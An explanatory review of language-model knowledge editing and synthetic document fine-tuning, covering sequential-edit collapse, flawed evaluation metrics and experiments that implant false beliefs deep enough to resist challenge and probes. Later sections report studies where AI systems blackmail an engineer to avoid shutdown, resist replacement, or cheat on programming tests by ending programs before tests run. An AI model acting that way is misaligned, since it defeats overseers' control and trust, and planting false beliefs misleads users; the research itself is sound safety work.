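
### When the right answer is undetermined

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers often can't say what an edited model should answer. A false claim could be true in many possible worlds. If Obama and Trudeau were compatriots, both might be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. An edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" also comes with no source, no supporting evidence and no conversation that might explain what someone meant by it.

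The Eiffel Tower edit has the same gap. It could mean that Gustave Eiffel's company built the tower in Rome, or that someone moved it there last year. In both cases the tower is in Italy, and the nearest river is almost certainly the Tiber. But the tower belongs on a list of the landmarks of Paris in 1900 only if it was moved. Even the country depends on assuming that Rome is still in Italy, which the edit doesn't specify. RippleEdits and MQuAKE get definite answers by holding everything else fixed, which is reasonable but is their designers' choice.

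Many consequences are also uncertain. If biologists find that a new species is a vertebrate, the chance that it is venomous changes, but it is hard to say by how much. To calculate such changes exactly, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world. They generated a text of 204 million tokens from 100,000 facts about entities in Wikidata, a public database, and made some properties depend on others. A person's place of education, for example, affects their likely occupation. They trained a language model with 83 million parameters on the text and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data to serve as an ideal reasoner.

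The ideal reasoner counts sentences. If n of the N sentences about a person's education name a certain school, and there are K possible schools, the probability of that school is (n + 1)/(N + K). An edit counts as extra sentences, either 1,000 of them or just enough to bring the new school's probability to 95 percent. The probability of an occupation is then

P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school)

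where the sum runs over all schools. Suppose that 80 percent of people from school A are architects, compared with 10 percent from school B, and that everyone else is a politician. If a person has a 90 percent chance of having attended A and a 10 percent chance of B, the probability that they are an architect is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. After an edit that makes B 95 percent likely, it is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.135. The best answer has changed from architect to politician.

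Hase and colleagues edited the language model with a rank-one form of fine-tuning. The edited model gave the new fact in 100 percent of cases, and its answers about other subjects stayed almost unchanged. But when the ideal reasoner's answer to a dependent question changed, such as the person's occupation, the edited model matched the new answer only 1 percent of the time. Before the edit, it had matched the ideal reasoner on 97 percent of these questions.

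The comparison favours the ideal reasoner, which was given the dependencies between properties. The language model had to learn them from text, and it could do well in training by memorizing each person's occupation separately. The ideal reasoner's formula gives no special weight to the text about this particular person's occupation. The language model was also small, and it already made substantial errors on sentences with "and", "or" and "not" before any edit. Hase and colleagues expect that a larger model might do better.

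### What a missing ripple shows

If the edited model still names the Seine, the edit may be at fault, or the model may have been unable to join the two facts even before the edit. GPT-J completed only 40.5 percent of chains of facts it knew. The fairest evidence against an edit therefore comes from questions the model could answer beforehand. Shi tested edits on chains that the unedited models had completed with their own facts. Only 32 to 38 percent still worked after an edit with CaKE, compared with 68 to 81 percent with LEGIBLE. Failures on such chains count against the claim that the edit changed what the model knows, though the edit may still control the answer to the edited question.

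An edit's failure to change a related fact is weaker evidence about what the model had learned before the edit. If the tower's country remains France after its city has changed to Rome, the model may have learned the country from sentences that stated it directly and never derived it from the city. Or the model may be able to derive the country from the city, but the edit may have supplied the new city in a form the model can't use for that. Hase and colleagues add that a model may be reproducing its training text without keeping a consistent set of beliefs. The failure doesn't show where the model stored the tower's location in any of these cases.

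How a benchmark selects its questions can also distort the results. RippleEdits scores only edits that pass an initial check, so two editors may be scored on different facts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* applied the benchmark to 100 edits, and between 18 and 99 passed, depending on the model and method. The paper warns against comparing the scores directly. An editor that succeeds only on easy facts could score higher on ripple effects than one that also succeeds on hard ones.

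When an edited model correctly answers a question about a consequence of the new fact, that is good evidence for the edit, provided that nobody trained the model on that consequence. Shi found that all of CaKE's gains over plain fine-tuning came from questions whose answers were already in CaKE's training text. If an editor had trained the model to answer "the Tiber", that answer would show little about whether the model had connected the tower with Rome.

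## A thousand edits in a row

Most researchers test each edit alone, on a fresh copy of the model. But a developer who wants to keep a model's facts up to date would have to make hundreds or thousands of edits to the same copy, which people would then use for many unrelated tasks. Under these conditions, known as sequential editing, methods that work well for a single edit can fail completely.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, edited Llama-3.1-8B repeatedly with ROME. The model gave the new answer 80 percent of the time after one edit, 73 percent after ten, 43 percent after 20 and 2 percent after 50. With MEMIT, the figure was still 71 percent after 500 edits but had fallen to zero by 1,000.

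### Why later edits undo earlier ones

Each edit slightly changes the output for other keys, including the keys of earlier edits. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Yang, Sun and colleagues used MEMIT to make 100 edits to Llama-3-8B in five batches of 20, and retested the earlier batches after each new one. The first batch worked well at first, but its success fell sharply as more batches followed. Later batches also worked less well from the start. MEMIT had managed 10,000 edits on GPT-J because it solved for all of them at once rather than in sequence.

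The edited matrix also grows. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, measure its size by ‖W‖², the sum of its squared entries. For a ROME edit with C as the identity matrix, they show that

‖W′‖² = ‖W‖² + (‖v\*‖² − ‖Wk\*‖²) / ‖k\*‖²

The matrix therefore grows whenever the new value v\* is longer than the old output Wk\*. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the old output (1, 0) and the new value (0, 1) had the same length, so ‖W‖² stayed at 2. If the new value had been (0, 2), ‖W‖² would have risen to 5.

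In practice the new values tend to be longer, and the gap widens as the matrix grows. These longer values enlarge the matrix further, so its growth is roughly exponential. If each edit added only 0.1 percent to ‖W‖², 1,000 edits would multiply it by 2.7. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) reports that the edited matrices in Llama 3 8B grew to more than ten times their original norm under MEMIT, while the matrices in other layers stayed the same.

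*Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) found such growth with four editing methods on GPT-2 XL, along with falling scores on other tasks. These results could mean only that growth and damage both increase with the number of edits. Liu and colleagues have better evidence that growth causes much of the damage. They rescaled each new value to the typical length of new values in the unedited model without changing its direction, which raised average editing success from 51.9 to 89.3 percent.

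After 20,877 single edits to Llama 3 8B, their method still had 98.0 percent edit success on CounterFact, but specificity had fallen from 89.8 to 60.4 percent, so controlling the length doesn't prevent all the damage. There may also be other ways to intervene. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) protects the directions in which the original matrix acts most strongly, which also restrains the matrix's growth.

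### Writing only in unused directions

MEMIT balances the error on new facts against the error on old ones, so each batch can sacrifice a little of the old. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to remove this trade-off by confining each change to directions that the old keys don't use:

1. Collect 100,000 keys from Wikipedia text and make them the columns of a matrix K₀. A change Δ leaves the outputs for all these keys alone if ΔK₀ = 0.
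2. Find the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. Each is a direction in the space of keys, and its eigenvalue is the sum of the squared components of the sampled keys along it.
3. Keep the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are close to zero, put them in a matrix Û, and compute P = ÛÛᵀ. Multiplying a key by P keeps only its component along these nearly unused directions, so PK₀ is close to zero.
4. Change W by ΔP instead of Δ, and choose Δ to

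minimize ‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔPK_p‖² + ‖ΔP‖²

Here K₁ and V₁ contain the new keys and values, and K_p contains the keys of earlier edits. The first term writes the new facts, the second protects earlier edits, and the third keeps the change small. The objective no longer needs a term for K₀, because ΔPK₀ is close to zero whatever Δ is. Even after thousands of such changes, the outputs for the sampled keys should stay almost the same.

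A two-dimensional example shows the benefit and the drawback. Suppose every sampled key lies along (0, 1), so that P keeps only the first component, and the edited key is (0.6, 0.8). The table gives the share of the wanted difference v\* − Wk\* that each key receives if the edit must succeed exactly.

| Key | Edit without projection | Edit with projection |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8), the edited key | 1 | 1 |
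| (0, 1), a sampled key | 0.8 | 0 |
| (1, 0), unlike any sampled key | 0.6 | 1.67 |

The projection leaves the output for the sampled key unchanged. But the edit can now use only the small part of its own key that lies in directions the sampled key doesn't use, so it needs a larger weight change along that part. As a result, the output for a key unlike any in the sample changes much more than before. If the edited key had no component in the unused directions, the edit would be impossible.

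Fang and colleagues used AlphaEdit and MEMIT to make 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100. Edit success was 98.9 percent with AlphaEdit and 65.7 percent with MEMIT, generalization was 94.2 and 64.7 percent, and specificity was 67.9 and 51.6 percent. On six general language tests, the model did as well after 3,000 AlphaEdit edits as before, whereas the older methods brought its scores close to zero by about 2,000 edits.

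But specificity had been 89.5 percent before editing, so AlphaEdit still changed many neighbouring facts. Its guarantee covers only the sampled keys, and even for those it is approximate. A key in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 components, and 100,000 keys will normally use every direction at least slightly. Fang and colleagues therefore treat a direction as unused if its eigenvalue is below 0.01. The Louvre's key may well share some of these directions with the Eiffel Tower's.

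Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the main scores at 2,000 edits. At 5,000, edit success was between 48 and 49 percent in all four models they tested, about what guessing between the old and new answers would give. At 10,000, it was back up to 97.8 percent in GPT-J and 69.4 percent in Llama 3 8B. More edits should not repair a broken model, so the test at 5,000 may have been faulty, which Suresh and Hariharan do not rule out. Their capability tests are easier to interpret, with Llama 3 8B's MMLU score falling from about 0.6 to about 0.1 over the 10,000 edits.

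How well the method works also depends on the model's design. It worked on Qwen2.5-3B, where specificity fell only from 84.0 to 80.0 percent, but on Gemma-2 2B edit success was 45 percent. Suresh and Hariharan suspect the cause is that Gemma-2 rescales each MLP layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, a step that AlphaEdit's calculation leaves out.

### Giving away part of the answer

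Many high scores in editing papers come from teacher forcing, the kind of test that hid Vision-R1's failures. Suppose an edit should make a model answer "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", but the model begins with "Illinois". The test counts the first word as wrong, then gives the model "Massachusetts" and has it predict the next word. Nearly any model will continue with "Institute of Technology", so the edited model gets three of the four words right without having learned the fact.

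A user can't supply the correct words as the model writes, so one early mistake can spoil the rest of an answer. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) therefore treats answers the model writes by itself as a core test.

Yang and colleagues built a more realistic test, QAEdit, from 19,249 ordinary quiz questions, such as whom the photographer Grete Stern married. They edited only answers the model got wrong. Across three models, six editing methods averaged about 96 percent with the usual scoring but 38.9 percent with realistic scoring, even though the model held only one edit at a time.

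Teacher forcing was one of four differences between the two kinds of scoring. Yang and colleagues changed them one after another on Llama-3-8B, using 3,000 questions. The table shows the scores as percentages.

| Test | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual scoring | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Task instructions added to the prompt | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
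| Model also writes every word itself | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Another model also judges the whole answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Model also decides when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

Removing teacher forcing lowered ROME's score by eight points, but letting the model decide when to stop lowered it by 23. The usual test cuts the answer off at the length of the correct one, which hides whatever the model would write next. One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, then kept repeating his name. Another said that April Fools' Day ends at noon on April 1st, then added "on April 2nd". A user could still use the first answer, so some of these failures have more to do with stopping than with the fact itself.

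Yang and colleagues then made 1,000 edits, one after another. On the realistic test, fine-tuning averaged 40.5 percent across the three models, and the other methods averaged about 2.8 percent. ROME and MEMIT never exceeded 0.2 percent. But the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B answered only 0.4 percent of unrelated questions correctly. The comparison did not include AlphaEdit, but Ren and colleagues tested it with answers the model wrote itself. After they edited all of their zsRE questions into Llama-3.1-8B, the model gave 69.5 percent of the new answers.

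### What specificity scores miss

The usual specificity test on CounterFact compares only two answers, the original one and the one the edit introduced. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome and the model now places the Louvre in London, the model still passes as long as it assigns Paris a higher probability than Rome for the Louvre.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, found a second problem in zsRE, where the test compares the model's answer with a fixed correct one. Before any edit, Llama 3 8B's answers matched the dataset's on only about 33 percent of the questions, so on the rest the test can't show that an edit preserved the model's knowledge. The model still got 37.6 percent of the answer tokens right on those questions under teacher forcing, because many tokens are easy to guess from the ones before.

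They propose comparing the edited model with the original instead of with a correct answer. For each unrelated question, they list the k most probable next tokens before and after the edit, and compute

agreement = (number of tokens on both lists) / k

With k = 1, this is the share of questions whose most probable next token stays the same. They tested it on Llama 3 8B with 2,000 edits made in a single batch.

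| Measure | Before editing | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact: usual specificity | 89.3% | 87.7% | 87.2% |
| CounterFact: same top token | 100% | 76.8% | 71.2% |
| zsRE: usual specificity | 38.6% | 43.3% | 45.3% |
| zsRE: same top token | 100% | 46.0% | 32.6% |

On zsRE, the usual specificity score rose after editing, even though the most probable next token changed for more than half of the questions. The score also changed little with λ, MEMIT's weight on old associations. When Liu and colleagues raised λ from 150 to 1.5 million on CounterFact, the score rose only from 87.1 to 89.7 percent, while agreement rose from 74.1 to 95.4 percent.

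Their measure has the opposite weakness, because it also counts harmless changes. A model that used to begin its answer with "The" and now begins with the name has changed its top token but may know as much as before. Training on thousands of short answers could easily cause this shift, which would also explain why the usual zsRE score rose. The lower agreement under AlphaEdit shows that its projection leaves a good deal of unrelated behaviour unprotected, but it doesn't prove that AlphaEdit damaged more facts than MEMIT. AlphaEdit also wasn't designed for editing in a single batch.

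### Small changes in weak directions

Ren and colleagues propose a reason why small edits could have wide effects. Activations vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. If n activations, measured from their average, have a typical size of σ/√n along a direction, and an edit shifts the activation by c along it, the relative change is

R = |c| / (σ/√n) = √n |c| / σ

A shift of 0.1 is 1 percent of the typical size in a direction where that size is 10, but ten times the typical size in a direction where it is 0.01. In layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, the largest σ is about four million times the smallest. If successive edits push the same way, R grows in proportion to the number of edits.

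This argument assumes that each edit is small and that the directions stay the same from one edit to the next. Ren and colleagues found that the weak directions change quickly, and they call their account a hypothesis that experiments could refute. The main gap in the account is that it doesn't show that a large R makes behaviour worse, since later layers may ignore the weak directions. In Llama-2-13B, R was above 1 in more than 99.9 percent of directions after a single AlphaEdit edit, at six of the eight measured layers. Models usually still work after a single edit, so an R above 1 can't by itself mean serious damage.

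R and performance moved in opposite directions for MEMIT (rank correlation of −0.96 with edit success) and for ROME (−0.86). But R and damage both increase with the number of edits, so they would be correlated even if one did not cause the other. For AlphaEdit, the correlation was only −0.20 and could be due to chance. The theory therefore gives a plausible reason to expect damage, but it doesn't set a limit on how many edits a model can take.

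The experiments in the same paper are stronger evidence. The first three columns of results below give the percentage of new answers that Llama-3.1-8B produced. In each cell, the first number is for facts where the model had been more confident of its original, wrong answer, and the second is for facts where it had been less confident. The last two columns give the average accuracy of a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on five sets of mathematics problems. It scored 53.5 percent before editing.

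| Editor | 1 edit | 10 edits | 100 edits | Mathematics after 10 | Mathematics after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 86 / 75 | 83 / 83 | 84 / 79 | 53.9% | 53.1% |
| MEMIT | 85 / 66 | 80 / 72 | 70 / 62 | not tested | not tested |
| ROME | 83 / 78 | 68 / 51 | 6 / 0 | 50.7% | 0.0% |
| MEND | 23 / 19 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

After 100 ROME edits, the reasoning model solved no problems, while 100 AlphaEdit edits made almost no difference. The choice of method therefore matters more at this scale than you would expect from a general argument about weak directions. A simple system that looks up the new facts and puts them in the prompt did better on new answers than every weight edit, scoring 84.4 percent on the full zsRE set, but it makes each answer slower.

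### Deciding whether to believe a document

Many deployed models answer using documents that a search system retrieves, and they have to choose between a document and the facts stored in their weights when the two disagree. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, tested whether 1,000 edits change this choice for unedited facts.

Anand took questions that Qwen2.5-7B answers correctly and confidently, and wrote passages for each. One passage agreed with the remembered answer. The others gave a different answer, either as a genuine update, as a plain false claim, or as a false claim with an appeal to authority. For a question q and a passage c, Anand measured the model's preference between the two answers:

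M = log P(other answer | q, c) − log P(remembered answer | q, c)

A positive M means that the model favours the other answer. If the model distinguishes well between cases, M should be strongly positive for some and strongly negative for others. Anand therefore looked at the spread of M across 174 questions. The average can hide a change, because increases in M on some questions can cancel out decreases on others.

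A smaller spread would do no harm if, for example, every M shrank by half, because the model would choose the same answers and be most confident about the same ones. So Anand also ranked the decisions by confidence and measured how many errors the model would make if it answered only its most confident 10 percent, 20 percent and so on. The area under this curve rises when confidence becomes a worse guide to correctness.

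The edits came from CounterFact and shared no subjects with the test questions. One editor was LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small low-rank matrices added to the original weights, and Anand ran it with cautious settings. For comparison, Anand also added random low-rank changes to the same layers, of the same size as the real edits.

| After 1,000 edits | MMLU | Perplexity | Spread of M on false claims | Rise in error area |
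|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 62.75% | 9.80 | 100% | 0 |
| Random change of matched size | 62.50% | 9.90 | 98% | 0.005 |
| Cautious LoRA | 62.75% | 28.96 | 64% | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 60.50% | 11.49 | 62% | 0.102 |

LoRA left the MMLU score unchanged, but the spread fell by 36 percent and the error area rose 20 times as much as with the random change. On the most confident quarter of decisions, the error rate rose from 21.7 to 34.2 percent after editing. LoRA made the model rely more on its memory and MEMIT made it rely more on the passages, but both made it worse at choosing which to use.

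LoRA may have damaged the model more generally even though its MMLU score didn't change. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, tripled. MMLU could also have missed small losses, because the scores are all multiples of 0.25 percentage points, which suggests a sample of 400 questions. MEMIT is the better evidence that the problem isn't just general damage, because it raised perplexity only slightly. Anand also tried random changes of increasing strength. One cut MMLU to 37.25 percent, far below MEMIT's 60.50, but raised the error area by only 0.088.

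It is unclear how much of the LoRA effect comes from the new facts. Using a more aggressive LoRA setting, Anand repeated the training with the target answers shuffled among the edits. At 100 edits, the shuffled training shrank the spread about as much as the real edits did, so the training procedure alone could produce that effect. At 1,000 edits, it destroyed the model, so the comparison was no longer informative.

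The damage also appeared in actual retrieval. Anand gave the model the three best matches from a collection in which every question had a correct, an outdated and a deliberately misleading document. Accuracy fell from 59.2 percent before editing to 47.1 percent with LoRA and 45.4 percent with MEMIT. The test was harsh because retrieval returned all three documents for every question. On a second model, Mistral-7B, LoRA also raised the error area, but the increase ranged from 0.047 to 0.149 depending on the order of the same 1,000 edits.

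AlphaEdit did worst. After 1,000 edits, Qwen2.5-7B scored 27.5 percent on MMLU, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. The standard editing scores did not show this damage, since edit success was 100 percent and specificity looked normal. Applying the same edits in two other orders gave MMLU scores of 24.5 and 51.75 percent, and using larger batches of 200 edits gave 57.5 percent. Anand had estimated the keys to preserve from 20,000 text samples instead of the usual 100,000, which may have weakened the projection.

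### Local in the weights, but not in behaviour

MEMIT's edits to Qwen2.5-7B were local in the sense that they changed five matrices, and also in the sense that the usual tests found little change in unrelated answers. But the edits also changed how the model weighed evidence about subjects that appeared in none of them, while a random change of the same size in the same layers did not. So edits should be called local only with respect to particular tests. A high specificity score is evidence that the tested answers stayed the same, but not that the rest of the model's behaviour did.

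Checking each edited layer separately would not have revealed the problem either. Anand saved MEMIT's changes and applied them one layer at a time. Any single layer's change left the spread between 97 and 103 percent of its original value, while all five together reduced it to 62 percent. Applying any four reduced it to between 79 and 85 percent. The effect depends on the layers in combination, so it would be a mistake to look for a single layer that determines the model's beliefs.

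AlphaEdit's guarantee has a similar gap. It covers the output of one matrix for a sample of keys, but people care about what the whole model writes. Widespread damage also doesn't show that the edited facts were stored throughout the model, because changing a few matrices can affect every later layer wherever the facts were stored. Anand measured the model only after 100 and 1,000 edits, so it is unknown how much a single edit contributes to the damage.

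## Teaching a model a false belief with written documents

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit change matrices chosen in advance. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared AlphaEdit with synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on thousands of generated articles, textbook passages and other documents, all written as if a false claim were true. This training adjusts the weights wherever that helps the model predict the documents.

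### From an invented world to 40,000 documents

The method starts from a description of a world in which the false claim is true. One such claim was that cakes are normally baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. Each description is several paragraphs long and includes background, supporting reasons and possible consequences. This detail settles some of the questions that a one-line edit leaves open. For example, a description that put the Eiffel Tower in Rome could include whether someone moved it there.

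Slocum and colleagues then followed these steps:

1. A language model lists types of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles and academic papers, and proposes specific documents of each type.
2. It writes the documents, each about 500 tokens long, then criticizes and revises them.
3. The researchers put the same short tag in front of every document and add an equal number of ordinary web pages.
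4. They fine-tune the model to predict this text token by token, as in its original training, but don't train it to predict the tag.

Most experiments fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 documents per claim, which cost about $80 to generate. The fine-tuning used LoRA with a rank of 64, so it could add up to 64 directions to a matrix's output, whereas a ROME edit adds one.

Models trained on the documents alone tend to bring up the claim where it doesn't belong. One that had learned a false history of a drug for the disease ALS mentioned the drug when giving advice on writing fiction. The tag and the web pages reduce this side effect. The model can learn to write about the claim mainly when the tag is present, while still using the claim when a question depends on it.

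Variety among the documents mattered more than realism. Training on 40,000 paraphrases of the description worked about as well as training on varied documents when the researchers asked the model about the claim directly, but much worse when they asked about its consequences. Replacing invented experts and institutions with famous ones made no difference.

### Three tests of depth

A model can repeat a claim without treating it as knowledge. Slocum and colleagues call a belief deep if the model uses it in related reasoning, keeps it when challenged, and represents it internally as it does true statements. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, by three methods. The first was document training. The second was a system prompt, the best of 20 that Claude wrote to be as convincing as possible. The third was AlphaEdit, for which they split each claim's description into single-sentence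 edits.

To see whether the model used a claim, the researchers gave it tasks that never mentioned the claim. For the cake claim, the model had to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in bakery kitchens, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one better, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers.

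Training on documents and prompting both worked well on these tasks, except with the most absurd claims, while AlphaEdit mostly failed. One false claim was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices that follow the Fibonacci sequence. When the researchers asked for a better trading program, the document-trained model built this theory into the program and cited the researcher who had supposedly discovered it. The model edited with AlphaEdit only included Fibonacci price levels, a real charting tool, in a list of indicators.

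In the second test, Slocum and colleagues told the model that someone had just trained it on something false and that it should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text supporting the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, but document-trained models usually kept it, and some tried to persuade their opponent. Longer reasoning made little difference. Qwen3-32B wrote up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning and changed its position partway through in at most 10 percent of cases.

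The comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because it needs a short subject and a short object, and many clauses in the descriptions have neither. Giving it more rewordings of each clause did not help. The documents also had an advantage on the first test, because the descriptions behind them include some of the claim's consequences. As with CaKE, an answer that was already in the training text is weak evidence that the model worked it out. Some effects were so far from the original claim that the model is less likely to have just repeated the documents. For example, a model trained on a false law of gravity changed its estimates of the chances of finding planets around other stars. A stricter test would remove from the documents every consequence that the questions ask about.

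For the third test, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on activations from layer 35 to tell ordinary true statements from false ones. They then applied it to pairs of statements, one agreeing with the implanted claim and one with the truth. An edit passed only if the probe classified the false statement as true and the true one as false. For most claims, edits made with documents and edits made with prompts both passed. But the prompted models had abandoned the same claims under pressure, so passing this test is not enough to show a lasting belief.

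In a stricter version, the researchers looked for any direction in the activations that separates implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in one copy of Llama 3.1 8B and also used 20 topics they had not trained it on. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every topic. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods.

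That doesn't prove that the model disbelieved them. Slocum and colleagues found that one such probe relied partly on features for hypothetical situations and for how normal a text seems. The generated documents contain unusually many words expressing surprise, which the probe may have picked up. The implanted true claims partly controlled for this, since they also came from generated documents.

### Which false claims resisted

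The claims fell into four groups. The table shows how document training did on the two hardest tests.

| Kind of claim | Example | When challenged | Strict probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually kept | Missed all |
| Event before they end | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually kept | Missed 3 of 5 |
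| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Usually kept | Detected |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often abandoned | Detected |

Success with the first group is less impressive than it seems, because many of those claims deny a surprising event that really happened, and the unedited model often treated them as plausible already.

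The best predictor of success was the probability that the unedited model gave to the false answer on multiple-choice questions. It accounted for about 60 percent of the variation between claims on most measures. A false report about one golfer contradicts a few news stories, but an inverse cube law contradicts much of what the model has learned about physics. Belief in most claims appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, but belief in obvious falsehoods kept growing as more were added.

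Further experiments suggest that the model's recognition of the documents as fake is only a small part of why the obvious falsehoods failed. When asked, Llama rated the documents on most topics as clearly machine-written, but it learned from them anyway. A notice at the top of each document, stating that its purpose was to make models believe something false, weakened belief only in the obvious falsehoods. Training instead on conversations whose instructions told the model to pretend that the claim was true prevented belief in every group. The model apparently learned to play a part, and stopped when the instructions were gone.

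A model trained on a false claim can accept it in one task and reject it in another. After training on the inverse cube law, the model used it to solve physics problems but identified it as an error when asked to criticize a text that contained it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that an implanted belief might still be role-play or depend on context, and that checking whether a model holds such a belief is about as hard as checking what an ordinary model believes.

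### From facts to character

Researchers have also used such documents to change what models learn about their own training, about how AI systems behave and, in *Social Priors* (2026), about the people who use the models. Anthropic uses the method in training its Claude models. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduces the company's constitution for Claude, a long description of the values and behaviour it wants Claude to have. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues trained experimental models on documents about this constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well, then tested the models in fictional scenarios where an AI could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

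Training on a large set of documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although none of the stories was written for these scenarios. In a separate experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. Anthropic has applied the techniques from the post to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

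Documents taught the constitution's content better than conversations made from the same material, but conversations could also be very effective at changing behaviour. Three million tokens of carefully written advice to users facing ethical dilemmas cut misconduct in three such scenarios from 22 percent to about 1 percent. Kutasov and colleagues also found that their models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think", so a model can learn a description of Claude without fully applying it to itself.

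Documents can also influence what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that gave different reasons for liking the same cheeses. The reason was affordability for the first copy and American origin for the second. Both copies then received identical training on cheese preferences. Afterwards, the first preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second expressed more pro-American political opinions.

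Li and colleagues used the same approach to teach two larger models principles about accepting replacement. Training on documents and then on example conversations reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68 to 5 percent in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 percent in Qwen3-32B. Without the documents, training on example conversations with written reasoning reduced it only to 48 and 14 percent. But with many more of these conversations, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents.

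OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reported a mostly negative result. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents, taken from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), about AI systems that choose to behave well, and a second copy on documents about AI systems that behave badly. After training in reasoning, the copies differed in the expected direction on multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, but they scored about the same on most conversation tests. On tests with autonomous tasks, neither differed reliably from a copy trained on no such documents.

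The two companies' results don't directly contradict each other, because their experiments differed. OpenAI's documents described choices in fictional scenarios, while Anthropic's also explained a set of principles and presented them as Claude's own. OpenAI also left out all other safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, whereas Li and colleagues found that documents worked best when combined with such training.

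### A belief that did not guide later learning

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested how deeply a model holds a belief without relying on its answers about that belief. Models that learn to cheat on programming tests, for example by ending the program before any test runs, can become harmful in other ways. Telling the model in its prompt during training that such cheating is acceptable largely prevents this wider harm. Jose and Stastny tested whether training a model on documents with a similar message, before it learns to cheat, could have the same effect.

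Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then approved of cheating in direct questions, in related tasks and in debates, so the belief looked deep by tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues. But the documents made the model's misbehaviour worse after reinforcement learning had taught it to cheat. Its misbehaviour scores were between 0.37 and 0.55 across four runs with the documents, and between 0.25 and 0.36 across five runs without them.

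In a second experiment, the documents described models that cheat as preferring to judge actions by their consequences, a link the original model didn't have. When this model learned to cheat, its answers to ethical questions did shift towards consequences. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association but don't easily override an old one, such as that between cheating and bad character. Plausibility played a similar role in the earlier results. But Jose and Stastny tested only one model and one set of programming problems, and the claim that cheating is acceptable is a value judgement, unlike the claims about cakes or concrete.

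Slocum and colleagues found that beliefs from documents survived challenges better than beliefs from prompts, but here the prompt controlled later learning and the documents did not. The depth of a belief therefore seems to consist of several properties, and a belief can have some without the others.

### What the training changes inside

The documents controlled the models' factual answers better than AlphaEdit did, but this doesn't show where a model stores a belief, because nobody compared different locations in the model. Targeted edits didn't provide much better evidence, since ROME works at almost every layer. Using documents instead of targeted edits therefore loses less information about storage than it might seem.

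Slocum and colleagues repeated the document training with LoRA of rank one, so that the change to each trained matrix had the same form as a ROME edit. After one pass through the documents, this worked much worse than rank 64, but after ten passes it also produced strong belief. A deep belief therefore doesn't need a complicated change to any single matrix, though the experiment doesn't show where in the model the change occurs.

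They also measured how training shifts the activations on text that has nothing to do with the claim. For 2,000 samples of web text, they computed

d = average of (h_after − h_before)

where h_before and h_after are the activations at layer 15 of Qwen3-1.7B before and after training. When they translated d into tokens, many were related to the implanted claim. Adding more of d to the trained model made it write text resembling the training documents. So part of what the model learned acts like a constant push towards the topic, similar to the constant vectors that Syed found in the edits against loops.

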